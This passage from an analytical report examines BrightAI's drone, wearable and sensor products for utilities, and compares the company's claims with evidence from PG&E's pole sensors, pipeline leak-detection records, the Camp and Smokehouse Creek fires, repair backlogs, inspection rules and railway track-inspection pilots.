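BrightAI's page for power companies describes its work with Osmose mostly in the future tense. Autonomous drones "will provide" frequent large-scale inspections, and the system was to expand nationwide, with fixed-wing drones, by 2026. In late 2026, BrightAI's home page describes "semi-autonomous inspections" with pilots in the field, and its page on robots and drones lists quadcopters, ground robots and the pipe sensor head but no fixed-wing aircraft. BrightAI may be using fixed-wing drones that it doesn't advertise, but its published material suggests that piloted quadcopters are in service and the fully autonomous fleet is still a plan.

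Inspecting lines by drone has been difficult partly because of regulation. American drone pilots normally have to keep the aircraft in sight, which limits each flight to a short stretch of line. In April 2025, Osmose (2025) announced that the Federal Aviation Administration had given it a waiver to fly beyond that distance. The waiver applies nationwide in Class G airspace, the uncontrolled airspace near the ground and away from busy airports. One team can now cover much more line without moving its truck, but the waiver does not show that the drones can operate without pilots.

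Osmose now sells a drone service called Flight.AI. According to Osmose's *The Next Generation of Grid Safety and Resilience*, the drones take colour and infrared images of pole tops, crossarms, transformers and insulators, and the service analyses them without an internet connection. The page doesn't name BrightAI, but its description closely matches BrightAI's account of the partnership, so the service probably uses BrightAI's technology. This is an inference, because Osmose also works with its own staff and other suppliers.

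Flight.AI saves storage space by keeping "only critical defect information". If the software discards the pictures in which it found nothing, nobody can check after a failure whether it missed the fault, and an engineer who finds a small crack in 2030 can't compare it with a picture of the same spot from 2026. Hawkinson's promised record of how assets wear out would also need pictures of healthy poles.

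BrightAI's best-known figure for its drones is a three- to fivefold increase in productivity. On an older product page, BrightAI compared its system with "manual drone operations". On its home page, it now claims the same increase in "automated inspection productivity", and on its oil and gas page it promises inspections that are three to five times faster. Neither page gives a clear baseline. If the comparison is still with drones flown by hand, the figure doesn't show how much a utility would save by switching from inspectors on foot.

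Fourfold productivity reduces only the labour cost of an inspection, and the utility still has to pay for the drone, the truck and the software. If the pilot's time were half the cost of a flight, the total would fall only to 62.5% of the original. The $250 flight in the example above is therefore optimistic for a $1,000 job, unless labour makes up almost the whole cost.

Other utilities' experience shows that the basic method works. Idaho National Laboratory rates drone inspection within the pilot's sight at level 8 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, because several large utilities, including Duke Energy, Florida Power & Light and PG&E, have used it repeatedly and at scale. NVIDIA, which sells chips for AI, describes a power company's system that sorts inspection images in seconds, a task that used to take people weeks. These are measures of maturity and speed, but a utility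 deciding how often to fly also needs to know what share of the defects the system finds. It could measure that with a blind second inspection like Osmose's.

### An assistant for the person with the wrench

After a fault is found, somebody usually has to drive out and repair it. BrightAI's wearable device for this work comes in two models. The Pro model records sound, images and conditions around the technician, with precise GPS as an option. The 3D model has depth sensors for measuring structures.

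BrightAI's assistant software, "AI Foreman", draws on a database of manuals, training material and troubleshooting guides, and BrightAI adds records of what technicians do in the field. For the hot compressor bearing described earlier, it might suggest checking the lubrication first and write the report while the technician's hands are full. A separate tool for dispatchers ranks jobs by urgency and assigns each to the technician with the most relevant skills, according to SiliconANGLE.

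A related product, "AI Supervisor", gives managers "clear visibility into workforce productivity", so the device that helps technicians can also time their work. BrightAI presents this as a way to improve workflows, and it could well expose bad scheduling. But technicians who expect a manager to judge them by the recordings may leave the device in the truck, or avoid recording that a repair took two attempts. That would damage the data that is supposed to improve the assistant.

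BrightAI tells oil and gas companies that its wearables and assistants cut documentation time by 50%, and that autonomous inspections cut travel time by up to 70%. It doesn't describe how it measured either number. The documentation claim is plausible, because dictating a report is quicker than typing one in a truck. Neither figure measures repair quality, which an operator could test by giving the device to a random half of its technicians and comparing how often each group had to return to the same fault within a month.

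The company also reports that it has guided more than 70,000 frontline workers. Osmose employs about 4,000 people and Azuria about 2,000, so even if all of them used the assistant, they would make up less than a tenth of the total. The rest presumably work for other customers, such as the air-conditioning companies that use BrightAI's ComfortAI service, and many may use only a phone app. Justin Steere, a technician at one of these companies, says ComfortAI "eliminates the guesswork" and puts all the service data on his tablet.

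### Will there be more skilled jobs or fewer?

Hawkinson expects physical AI to increase the demand for tradespeople. In the commentary that QOSHE reposted, he writes that AI "won't replace skilled trades–it will require more of them" and will make them better at their work. His main argument is that the workforce is ageing. About 40% of skilled tradespeople are 45 or older, nearly half of those are at least 55, and fewer than 9% are between 19 and 24.

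The first of these figures is less alarming than it sounds, because a trade with equal numbers of workers of every age from 19 to 64 would have 43% aged 45 or older. The share of young workers is better evidence of a shortage. It is under 9%, compared with 13% if ages were evenly spread. At that share, the trades gain about 1.5% of their workforce a year from this age group, while around 2% a year approach retirement. The gap may be smaller because people also enter trades later in life, but the figures do suggest a shortage.

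A shortage of workers makes layoffs less likely, but it doesn't show that AI will create jobs. A company that cancelled all the truck rolls Hawkinson calls unnecessary would need fewer people. His prediction would hold only if repairs or new kinds of work replaced the cancelled trips.

The worked example gives some support to this idea. Under the cheapest schedule of crew visits, crews make 1.9 visits a year and respond to 0.2 failures. If each drone flight takes a quarter of the labour of a crew visit, the drone's 3.9 flights a year take about as much labour as one visit. Crews also make 0.9 repair trips and respond to 0.1 failures. Excluding repair time, both approaches take about two trips' worth of labour a year, but with the drone about half the work moves from looking for faults to going out to repair them.

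That result depends on the asset having a fault every year. Poles rarely have faults, so nearly all trips to them are inspections, and few repairs would replace those trips. In the same model, a drone flight at a quarter of the price would roughly double the optimal number of inspections but still halve the total labour they require. Most of the people who dig would keep their jobs for now because a drone can't inspect a pole below the ground, which has little to do with Hawkinson's argument.

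His prediction is less convincing about workers' skills than about their numbers. According to the Azuria case study, the software reduces "the skill requirements" for coding pipes and allows more crew members to cut laterals "with minimal training". The wearables page advertises that ordinary crews will be able to do complex structural analysis with less help from specialists. A contractor that can't find enough experienced operators would welcome this, and so would a beginner, who could do well-paid work sooner. An operator with twenty years' practice at finding laterals on a blurred screen has more to lose, because employers will pay less for that experience once a new colleague with an infrared camera can do the same job.

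## What trials and past failures show about continuous monitoring

BrightAI's published results are mostly testimonials and percentages, and the company does not appear to have published a trial comparing monitored equipment with similar unmonitored equipment. Better evidence comes from other companies' products, especially a pole sensor that the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) has installed by the thousand. Some of this evidence is encouraging, but it is stronger on finding broken lines quickly than on preventing breaks.

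### What BrightAI reports

BrightAI tells mining companies that its monitoring reduces unplanned downtime "by up to 50%", but it doesn't name a mine where this happened. Its industry pages give no numbers for most of the other benefits. For air conditioners, for example, it promises that more repairs will succeed on the first visit and writes that customer satisfaction "skyrockets".

Mike Adams, the chief executive of Osmose, calls BrightAI's platform "a game-changer", and Claire Larcombe of Pelsis describes feedback from the food and beverage industry as "outstanding". Neither mentions how many faults it caught or missed. Both companies sell services that use BrightAI's technology, so they gain from praising it, though they probably wouldn't publicly endorse a product that didn't work.

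BrightAI also lists four longer case studies, on Azuria's sewer relining, Horizon's air conditioners, Latham's pool measurements and Pelsis's insect traps. Only the air conditioners and the insect traps involve continuous monitoring, and neither is much like a power grid or a gas field. Kodiak's compressors seem the best match for the stickers, but Kodiak appears on the same page only as a logo.

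A customer with a few hundred compressors could fill this gap in a year. Suppose one compressor in five has an unplanned shutdown each year and the sensors really do halve that rate. If the customer put sensor stickers on 200 compressors chosen at random and left 200 others on the old schedule, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a statistically clear difference. BrightAI says an emergency shutdown in oil and gas costs more than $500,000. At that price, avoiding 20 shutdowns would save $10 million, so the trial should be affordable if the product works as BrightAI promises.

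### A similar sensor on power poles

The closest comparison to BrightAI's sticker on a power pole is the Gridscope, made by the American company Gridware. Crews fix this solar-powered box to existing poles. It measures vibration, sound and light, and alerts the utility if a branch hits the line, a wire falls or the pole breaks.

New York's utility Con Edison tried 100 line sensors in 2023, in areas prone to storms. It verified all three alerts it received, according to *Line Sensing Technology*, a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute, which took part in the pilot. EEPower's *Solar Powered Line Sensors Predict Wildfires* reports that Con Edison's own system corroborated 11 events in what seems to be the same pilot. Perhaps the sensors recorded 11 events and only three were serious enough for an alert. According to both accounts, there were no false alarms.

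This is a good result, but the sample is very small. With three correct alerts out of three, the true share of alerts that are correct could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 11 out of 11, the minimum rises to 76%. Even if the sensors had run for a full year with no false alarm, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as three a year per 100 sensors, or 3,000 a year on the network of 100,000 poles in the earlier example. The pilot also provides little evidence about how many problems the sensors missed.

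Staged tests are better for measuring missed faults because the engineers create every fault. At EPRI's test site in Lenox, Massachusetts, the Gridscopes detected branches striking a line and live wires on the ground, according to EPRI's *Incubatenergy Labs 2023 Final Report*. They also measured a pole's tilt to within one degree. That is accurate enough to detect a pole that a truck has hit, but it may be too coarse for early rot, because the top of a 12-metre pole moves about 20 centimetres when the pole leans by one degree.

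### What PG&E's sensors caught

PG&E has gone much further. At the end of 2024 it had Gridscopes at 10,080 locations along 779 miles of line, according to the *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025) by Filsinger Energy Partners, the consultancy that acts as the utility's independent safety monitor. That is about one every 125 metres. PG&E put the total at 900 miles, or about 3.5% of the miles where the fire risk is highest. Covering the rest at the same density would take around 300,000 more devices.

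PG&E also uses three other kinds of monitoring. After an alert, a crew inspects the equipment, and the company judges whether the fault would probably have started a fire. By 10 October 2025, it had counted nine faults that year that probably would have.

| Technology | What it measures | Miles covered, end of 2024 | Potential fires prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart meters | voltage and load at customers' homes | not given in miles | 6 |
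| Gridscope | vibration, sound and light at the pole | 779 | 1 |
| Early fault detection | radio signals from arcing and failing insulation | 654 | 1 |
| Distribution fault anticipation | small electrical disturbances on a circuit | 12,063 | 1 |

The smart meters, which were already installed, performed best, although PG&E had reviewed the problems they detected only since May. When a transformer's winding begins to fail, the voltage changes at the homes it supplies, and a machine-learning model can detect this pattern. Engineers then check the voltage graphs before anyone visits the site. PG&E recently retrained the model on transformers it had repaired in time in 2023 and 2024, as well as on those that failed. Adding the repaired transformers partly solves the problem that a successful repair leaves no failure for the model to learn from.

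The Gridscope covered only a small part of the network, so its one detection could well be a better rate per mile than the meters' six, but a single case is far too few to tell. The meters' success does suggest that an operator should first find out what its existing instruments can detect, because a new sensor is useful only for what it adds to them.

PG&E (2026) later raised the count to 17 potential fires for all of 2025. It described one case in Nevada County, California, where an engineer noticed a small anomaly on a circuit and sent a crew, who found melted insulation on a transformer and replaced the transformer before it failed. PG&E estimated that the fault could have started a 17-acre fire and caused up to $1.4 million in damage. This is the kind of case Hawkinson has in mind, where an alert during the warning period leads to the prompt repair of a fault that scheduled visits were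 unlikely to catch.

PG&E's announcement lists successes but doesn't give the number of faults missed or of trips that found nothing. The utility already investigates fires that start on its lines, so it could work out a detection rate quite easily by counting how many fires on monitored circuits started without an alert.

### Whether the sensors reduce the number of fires

Gridware's *Quantifying the Economic Value of Active Grid Response in High Fire-Risk Areas* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Cody Warner, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed PG&E's fires and outages from 2022 to 2025 in a study that Gridware funded. Circuits with Gridscopes had 48% fewer ignitions when PG&E had also switched on its "fast-trip" settings, which cut power within about a tenth of a second of a fault.

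The study uses difference-in-differences. Suppose ignitions fell from 20 to 8 on circuits that received sensors, and from 20 to 16 on similar circuits that did not. The weather or other safety work presumably explains the drop to 16, so the study attributes only the further drop from 16 to 8, a reduction of half, to the sensors. This is far better than comparing the monitored circuits before and after installation.

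The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Gridscopes, and there is reason to doubt that. Filsinger Energy Partners found that PG&E had chosen circuits for Gridscopes in 2024 and 2025 partly based on their fires and outages over the previous three years. Some circuits with many recent fires are dangerous, but others have just been unlucky and will probably have fewer fires the next year with or without sensors. Unless the comparison circuits had equally bad histories, the method would count some of that drop as an effect of the Gridscope.

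The number of ignitions on the monitored circuits is also likely to be small. PG&E had 113 ignitions in its high-risk districts in 2023, and 3.5% of that is about four a year. If the monitored circuits were twice as dangerous as average, they would have about eight. Even if the sensors had no effect, chance would reduce that to four or fewer in about one year in ten. Over two years, chance would reduce the expected 16 to eight or fewer only about 2% of the time. PG&E began its pilot in 2023 and reached 10,000 devices in 2024, so the four years of data contain perhaps two seasons with many sensors in place.

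Gridware's summary gives the 48% without a margin of error. PG&E told Filsinger Energy Partners that it would need several fire seasons to establish a statistically meaningful reduction, because its most recent sensors covered less than 1,000 miles. PG&E also credited the Gridscope with only one prevented fire by October 2025, though the true number may be higher because PG&E counts only cases that a crew confirmed. The Gridscope very likely helps to some extent, but 48% is probably too high to use for planning.

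The evidence on outages is stronger because outages are much more common than fires. In the study, outages were 16% shorter for the median customer in monitored areas, and 24% shorter on circuits with frequent outages. By the end of July 2025, PG&E had counted 515 Gridscope alerts that improved reliability. The alerts help because a dispatcher who knows which pole a tree has hit can send a crew straight there, instead of having them drive along the whole line looking for damage.

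But in those cases the tree has already fallen, and much of what the Gridscope detects is likewise a failure that has just happened, such as a broken pole or a wire on the ground. Responding quickly then matters more than predicting the failure. When a failure can start a fire within seconds, no crew can respond in time, so an automatic system has to cut the power. PG&E's system for fallen wires shut off power 360 times in 2024, and the company concluded that 55 of those shutoffs had probably prevented a fire. This kind of protection also causes outages. The average time customers spent without electricity rose by 188% between 2015 and 2024, which Filsinger Energy Partners attributes partly to fast-trip settings and deliberate shutoffs in dangerous weather.

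### How pipeline leaks come to light

For decades, pipeline operators have used computers to look for leaks. The usual method compares how much liquid enters a section of pipe with how much leaves it, after correcting for pressure and temperature. If the measurements are accurate to 1%, a line that carries 100,000 barrels a day could lose almost 1,000 barrels (42,000 gallons) a day without an alarm. Operators can lower the alarm threshold, but that causes more false alarms.

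The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US regulator, records how the operator first learned of each reported accident. Three analyses of such data found that operators seldom first learned of an accident from a computer system.

| Leaks | First noticed by automatic systems or control rooms | First noticed by the public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline spills, 2002 to July 2012 | 5% | 22% | InsideClimate News |
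| Hazardous liquid pipelines, 2012 study | 17% | more than the operators' systems | SEJ |
| Gas transmission pipelines, 2012 study | 16% | more than the operators' systems | SEJ |
| Local gas distribution, 2012 study | under 1% | more than the operators' systems | SEJ |
| Crude oil and fuel pipelines, six years to 2016 | 105 of 466 | 99 of 466 | Bangor Daily News |

The first row is from InsideClimate News' *Few Oil Pipeline Spills Detected by Much-Touted Technology*, which counted only spills detected by remote sensors. SEJ's *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* describes a PHMSA-commissioned study that counted leaks identified by control-room staff. That difference may explain much of the gap between 5% and 17%. The last row is from a Reuters analysis in Bangor Daily News, *Technology designed to detect US energy pipeline leaks often fails* (2016). Reuters also found that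 the main detection system on Colonial Pipeline's 5,500-mile fuel network detected none of the network's eight spills over 20 months.

Large leaks can escape notice too. E&E News' *Giant N.C. spill shows gaps in pipeline safety* describes a North Carolina leak that was the largest US gasoline pipeline spill outside a tank farm in records going back to 1968. The article explains that even the best systems can miss a small leak, which can then grow into a huge one. A slow leak is particularly hard to detect with a method that looks for a sudden imbalance.

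Two oil industry trade associations disputed the 2012 study in *API/AOPL Comments* (2012), complaining that the researchers had reviewed past accidents only in general terms and had not examined whether detection would have reduced the harm in each. The criticism is fair, because the table does not count a computer's detection of a leak if it came ten minutes after a passer-by phoned, although the computer would have been nearly as useful if nobody had phoned.

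The records also have gaps. *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways*, which examines 1,976 gas incidents from 2010 to 2024, notes that a leak enters the database only if somebody detects it and it is serious enough to report. Undetected leaks are therefore missing, which makes detection look better than it is. Leaks that a computer catches early and the operator stops before they reach the reporting threshold are missing too, which can make detection look worse. The database may also become less useful. In an April 2026 notice about its accident-reporting rules, PHMSA (2026) acknowledged objections from the advocacy groups Pipeline Safety Trust and Environmental Defense Fund that fewer reports would make trends harder to analyse.

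These figures are at least ten years old, and today's software may well do better, but they are still a useful warning because pipeline companies had also promised round-the-clock monitoring. TransCanada advertised 21,000 sensors that would report to its control centre every five seconds. Frequent readings don't help if a leak changes them by less than the measurement error.

A sensor attached to the pipe could detect a small leak from its sound or vibration, without comparing flows. But if each sensor could detect a leak up to 100 metres away in either direction, a network as long as Colonial's would need about 44,000 of them. Many would have to go on buried pipe, so someone would have to dig to install them and perhaps dig again to change the batteries.

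Water utilities face the same problem as local gas companies, whose control rooms caught fewer than 1% of leaks. Thousands of customers draw water at unpredictable times, so an operator can't easily tell a leak from a lot of people taking showers. Acoustic sensors avoid this by recording the noise that escaping water makes in the pipe. If two sensors are a distance D apart and the sound reaches one of them t seconds before the other, the leak is

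(D - vt) / 2

from the nearer sensor, where v is the speed of sound in the pipe. With sensors 200 metres apart, a speed of 1,200 metres a second and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the crew should dig 70 metres from the first sensor. Sound travels more slowly and fades sooner in plastic pipes, so they need sensors closer together. A small leak can run for months before a water main bursts, so a utility may have plenty of time to act on a correct alert.

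### The hook that caused the Camp Fire

In the failures that monitoring might have prevented, either nobody knew about the fault or somebody knew but the repair came too late. Nobody knew about the worn hook that broke on PG&E's transmission line and started the Camp Fire in 2018.

Probably no affordable permanent sensor would have detected the wear. The hook held up the equipment that carried the wire, and decades of metal rubbing against metal wore it down. It didn't carry current in normal use, so it wouldn't have heated up like a bad connector. The tower didn't lean. The wire would have hung perhaps a centimetre lower, which is far less than a long wire sags on a hot afternoon.

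A force sensor would also have missed the wear, because the hook carries the same weight as it gets thinner. If wear removes three quarters of the metal at one point, the stress there rises to four times its original value, but the measured force doesn't change. Only a strain gauge on the worn spot could detect the difference, and it would probably wear away with the metal. PG&E's early fault detection sensors pick up radio signals from arcing, so they might have detected sparks between loose parts, but a hook can wear down without sparking.

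The remaining option is drone photography, which Idaho National Laboratory prefers for such hardware. The fire is a weak argument for replacing visits with permanent sensors, but it isn't an argument against BrightAI, which also sells drone inspection.

A sensor could have reported the broken hook within seconds, but sparks would already have been falling. An automatic switch might have reduced the risk. By August 2025, PG&E had put fast-trip settings on 61 of the 525 transmission lines that cross areas of high fire risk, and some of the others can't use them. Even a very fast switch may leave time for an arc to drop hot metal into dry grass. Cutting the power before a windstorm is more reliable, but it leaves people without electricity even if nothing would have broken.

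### The pole that started the Smokehouse Creek Fire

The million-acre fire described earlier was the Smokehouse Creek Fire in the Texas Panhandle, the largest fire in the state's history. It began with a pole owned by Southwestern Public Service, which operates in Texas as Xcel Energy. Osmose, BrightAI's partner for power grids, had already inspected the pole.

Osmose inspected the pole in January 2024 and designated it a "priority one replacement", according to *Decayed power pole sparked the largest wildfire in state history* (2024), The Texas Tribune's report on a Texas House committee's findings. Osmose notified Xcel on 9 February that the pole needed replacing. On 26 February, 17 days later, the pole broke at ground level and its wires fell into dry grass. A tag on the pole warned workers not to climb it, according to the state's lawsuit against Xcel, quoted in Neeley's *TX Sues Xcel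 for 2024 Wildfire* (2025).

The main facts are not seriously disputed. Kevin Pierce, an investigator for the Texas A&M Forest Service, had already told the committee that a decayed pole caused the fire, according to The Texas Tribune's *Utility pole inspection company declines to testify at Texas Panhandle wildfire investigation* (2024). The committee cited an Xcel executive as its source for the designation, according to Insurance Journal (2024). This testimony is credible because Xcel had no reason to invent a warning that made it look worse. The companies' responsibility is disputed. Xcel acknowledges that its poles started the fire but denies negligence, and it has paid about $361 million to settle more than 200 claims, as The Texas Tribune reported when the state sued in December 2025.

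The lawsuit alleges that Xcel left the pole standing to save "only a few thousand dollars". Testimony by Adrian Rodriguez, the president of Southwestern Public Service, suggests a more ordinary explanation. The company's rules at the time allowed 12 months to replace such a pole, according to KTTZ's *Texas legislators talk accountability, loss, and recovery after historic Panhandle wildfire* (2024). If the company replaced poles at a steady rate over those 12 months, a given pole had less than a 5% chance of being replaced within 17 days, so Xcel could have followed its schedule and still had the fire.

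An inspector had correctly identified this pole as dangerous a few weeks before it broke. So the problem here was not infrequent inspection, though BrightAI warns on its page for power companies that inspections once every ten years leave the grid "vulnerable to emerging threats". A sensor's alert would have gone into the same queue as Osmose's. After the fire, the power company changed its rule so that crews replace such poles within days. That change required no new technology and would very likely have prevented the fire if made earlier.

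Monitoring could have helped in a different way, by finding the rot earlier. A pole in such bad condition in January 2024 had presumably been decaying for years. If a sensor had flagged it in 2022, even a 12-month queue would have been short enough. Xcel's separate visual inspections, every three to five years, were unlikely to find decay at the ground line. But earlier detection would require a sensor that can detect rot at the base of a pole, and BrightAI has not published evidence that its stickers can.

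A tilt sensor would have been too late to prevent the fire. It might have recorded the pole moving more than its neighbours in the wind that day, but a utility would need to trust that signal enough to shut off a whole line within minutes. An alert when the pole hit the ground could only have brought fire crews sooner, though that might still have been valuable, since the fire grew from 40,000 acres on the morning of 27 February to 250,000 that evening.

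A second Xcel pole broke the next day, southwest of Stinnett, and started another fire. The Texas Tribune's account of the lawsuit mentions a defect mark on the other pole but not on this one. If nobody had marked this one, its failure was of the first kind, and a good sensor might have made more difference there than at the marked pole.

### When the repair takes longer than the warning

The earlier model of inspection costs assumed that crews repair every fault immediately, but it can include a delay. If the mean warning period is 1/m years and a crew arrives L years after an inspector or sensor reports the fault, the asset survives the wait with probability exp(-mL). The results for the asset in the earlier example, which has an average warning period of one year, are as follows.

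| How the operator learns of the fault | Wait for repair | Faults that become failures |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor | 1 week | 2% |
| Perfect sensor | 1 month | 8% |
| Perfect sensor | 6 months | 39% |
| Perfect sensor | 12 months | 63% |
| Inspector every 0.53 years | 1 week | 24% |
| Inspector every 0.53 years | 12 months | 71% |

With a 12-month repair queue, replacing the inspector with a perfect sensor reduces failures only from 71% to 63%. Keeping the inspector and shortening the queue to a week reduces them to 24%. If repairs take more than about 100 days, the sensor does worse than the inspector with a one-week queue. An operator with a long backlog should therefore usually spend its next dollar on repairs. A shorter queue also makes early alerts more useful.

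The model understates the risk for an asset like the Texas pole. It treats an existing fault as equally likely to cause a failure on any day, but a pole that an inspector has given the highest priority is near the end of its warning period, so the first weeks of the wait are the most dangerous.

PG&E has a very large backlog of maintenance tags, its records of known defects that need repair. In 2024 it tried closing tags in groups along the same circuit. It closed about 8,200 of them, representing $100 million of work, or roughly $12,000 each. Filsinger Energy Partners reported that the preliminary plan for 2026 covered 50,000 open tags. At the same average cost, that work would come to about $600 million, six times BrightAI's new round.

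Grouping the repairs lowered the cost of replacing poles and other overhead equipment by nearly 20%, and PG&E reported 67% fewer outages where it grouped repairs than in other areas. But waiting to repair a whole circuit together leaves some defects unrepaired for longer. That is sensible for a slightly cracked crossarm but dangerous for a pole with a "do not climb" tag, so somebody has to keep sorting the urgent tags from the rest as the equipment gets worse.

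Cal Advocates, which represents utility customers before California's regulator, has made a similar complaint about PG&E's wires. It argued that an increase in fallen wires was probably a direct result of PG&E's failure to replace old conductors on time, and that the utility was overspending on emergency replacements. Cal Advocates has an interest in blaming the utility, but the pattern is plausible because money spent on emergencies isn't available for the planned work that would prevent later ones.

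Inspections can be late as well. PG&E planned drone patrols of 15 circuits with many unexplained outages to find urgent defects before the peak of the 2025 fire season. Other inspections took priority, and it expected to finish the patrols only in September. Texas lawmakers responded to the 2024 fires by requiring utilities to file wildfire plans, but only eight of 160 had done so by September 2026, according to *Most Texas utilities not complying with law on wildfire plans* (Lozano Carver, 2026).

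Monitoring might be most useful here for deciding which known defects can't wait. PG&E has about 201,000 trees that it wants to cut or trim but can't until it obtains permits or resolves other issues. If an inspection shows that one of these trees is failing or may fail within 60 days, crews deal with it without resolving those issues first. A sensor could detect a similar change in a pole's condition at any time.

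A utility could therefore put its sensors on the poles that inspectors have rejected and move them as those poles are replaced. In the earlier example of 100,000 poles, inspectors would reject about 190 a year. If no pole waited more than 12 months for a crew, monitoring them at $200 a year per sensor would cost at most $38,000 a year. The sensors would need to detect only that a weak pole was getting weaker, which is easier than finding one weak pole among thousands of sound ones. They would still give little warning before a sudden gust broke a pole, so the worst poles would need a brace or a replacement within days.

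## Inspection rules and security requirements

Regulators fix many inspection intervals, so an operator with excellent sensors may still have to send people out. In the earlier example, a legally required yearly visit would reduce the better sensor's saving from about $1,000 a year to about $600. Connecting thousands of devices to a power or water network also creates a security risk, which costs money to control.

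### Legal intervals for poles, pipelines and reservoirs

| Asset | Required inspection | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead distribution line, California | patrol | every year, or every 2 years in rural areas with lower fire risk |
| Overhead distribution line, California | detailed inspection | every 5 years |
| Wooden pole over 15 years old, California | intrusive inspection | within 10 years, then every 20 after a pass |
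| Gas transmission pipeline, US | patrol | 1 to 4 times a year |
| Oil or fuel pipeline, US | patrol | 26 times a year |
| Gas transmission pipeline near many people, US | integrity assessment | every 7 years |
| Oil or fuel pipeline where a spill would do most harm, US | integrity assessment | every 5 years |
| Large raised reservoir, England | inspection by an independent engineer | every 10 years |

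The California intervals come from General Order 165 of the state's utilities commission. A patrol is a quick look for obvious damage. In a detailed inspection, someone examines each piece of equipment and records its condition. Inspectors could do much of both with drone pictures. In an intrusive inspection, the inspector moves soil, takes samples or uses diagnostic tools that go beyond visual checks and instrument readings. Readings from a BrightAI sticker would very likely not count as an intrusive inspection.

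General Order 95, which covers how utilities build and maintain overhead lines, sets deadlines for repairs. A utility must fix an immediate hazard at once. For lesser defects that could start a fire, it has up to six months in the most fire-prone areas and up to twelve in the next category. If sensors found more defects, a utility would have more repairs to finish by a legal deadline, which could be a problem for one with a backlog like PG&E's.

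Pipeline patrols check the route for leaks, digging and earthmoving. In July 2025 the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, issued a rule confirming that operators could use drones and satellites for patrols, but withdrew it in October after objections. The advocacy group Pipeline Safety Trust had criticized the rulemaking procedure and questioned how well satellites perform. The agency proposed a revised version in April 2026 and does not appear to have made it final. PHMSA's *Integration of Innovative Remote Sensing Technologies for Right-of-Way Patrols* (2026) estimates that the change would save operators $26.2 million a year. The proposal keeps the number of patrols the same and requires current images. A stick-on pipe sensor would not qualify, because it cannot show an excavator approaching.

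A second proposal is closer to what BrightAI's sensors do. Many steel pipelines have rectifiers, which feed a small current into the pipe to slow corrosion, and operators must regularly check that they work. PHMSA has proposed letting operators of oil and carbon dioxide pipelines do this remotely, according to the law firm Beatty & Wozniak (2026). Gas pipeline operators have been able to do so since 2021. A remote reading shows whether the current is flowing, which is what an inspector would check on site, so it can replace most visits.

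An integrity assessment checks the pipe itself. Operators usually send an instrumented device through the pipe to measure its wall, or fill the pipe with water under pressure. Robots of a kind therefore already do legally required inspections, so a company selling a better one would have less need for a new rule than a company selling stick-on sensors.

In England, the Reservoirs Act 1975 relies on the judgement of qualified engineers. Instruments that measure seepage or movement can help these engineers and warn of problems between visits, but a water company must still have the reservoir inspected every ten years.

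### The railways' pilots

American railways have made the best-documented attempt to replace legally required visits with measurements. Federal rules dating from 1971 require inspectors to check busy main lines twice a week, usually from a truck that can drive on rails. The railways wanted to replace many of these inspections with lasers and cameras mounted on ordinary trains. These measure the track's geometry, including the distance between the rails, their relative height and how straight they run.

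Automatic track-measuring equipment measures the distance between the rails to within 0.04 inches, while an inspector with good hand tools is more likely to be within an eighth of an inch, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) report *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021). The FRA approved the first pilot in September 2018, on tracks in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming owned by the freight railway BNSF. Five other large railways followed. In each pilot, the railway was to measure the track more often and gradually reduce visual inspections if it met safety targets.

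The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) describes pilots that ran for 18 to 32 months, although the railways had asked for 12 to 18 months each. CSX never tried fewer than two visual inspections a week, so its 32 months of data could not show whether fewer would be safe.

The railways' main result was a large drop in geometry defects. The measuring equipment found 3.08 defects per 100 miles on the pilot tracks before the pilots, and the rate fell to 0.24 over the life of the programmes, according to the Association of American Railroads' *TGMS Waiver Petition* (2025). The industry average had been 5.91, so the railways had chosen tracks that already had fewer defects than usual.

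A 92% drop is good evidence that measuring track often, and repairing what the equipment finds, improves its geometry, but much weaker evidence that people can inspect it less often. Railways may use the equipment as much as they like without special permission. The regulator therefore had to decide whether frequently measured track would be as safe with fewer human inspections as with the full number, as the Fifth Circuit explained in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2024). A before-and-after comparison of geometry defects doesn't answer that question, because it leaves out every defect that the equipment can't measure.

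No geometry-related derailments had occurred on the test tracks by November 2021. This is reassuring, but a handful of routes would have had few anyway, since bad track caused only 382 reportable derailments nationwide in 2020.

### The union's objections

The inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, argues that automated measurement can detect only 26% of track defects and that people have to find the rest, such as rotten ties, loose fasteners, blocked drains and worn switches. Its president, Tony Cardwell, called the technology "a glorified tape measure" in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. The union has an interest in keeping inspectors' jobs, but the FRA agreed in 2023 that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by its rules.

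Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads replied that rotten ties and shifting stones eventually change the track's geometry, which the equipment will detect. This is true of many defects, but waiting for the geometry to change loses some warning time, since an inspector might see a tie rotting months before the rails move.

The two sides also quoted figures that seem impossible to reconcile. BNSF reported that manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, compared with 4.54 where it combined the technology with reduced inspections. The union counted defects in the records that two railways submitted in 2026.

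| Railway | All defects found by people | Geometry defects found by people | Defects found by the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

On BNSF's tracks, human inspectors found about ten times as many defects as the measuring equipment on trains, but 98% of what the inspectors found was unrelated to track geometry. The equipment found almost five times as many geometry defects as the inspectors did. If inspectors covered the track twice a week and the trains measured it once a month, the equipment found about forty times as many geometry defects per mile inspected.

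According to BNSF's records, inspectors found more of the most serious defects than the equipment did even on geometry, at least 42 compared with 10. The most likely explanation is that inspectors came more often and reached fast-growing defects first. If so, frequent measurements might work as well as frequent visits, but monthly measurements would not.

### The FRA's decision

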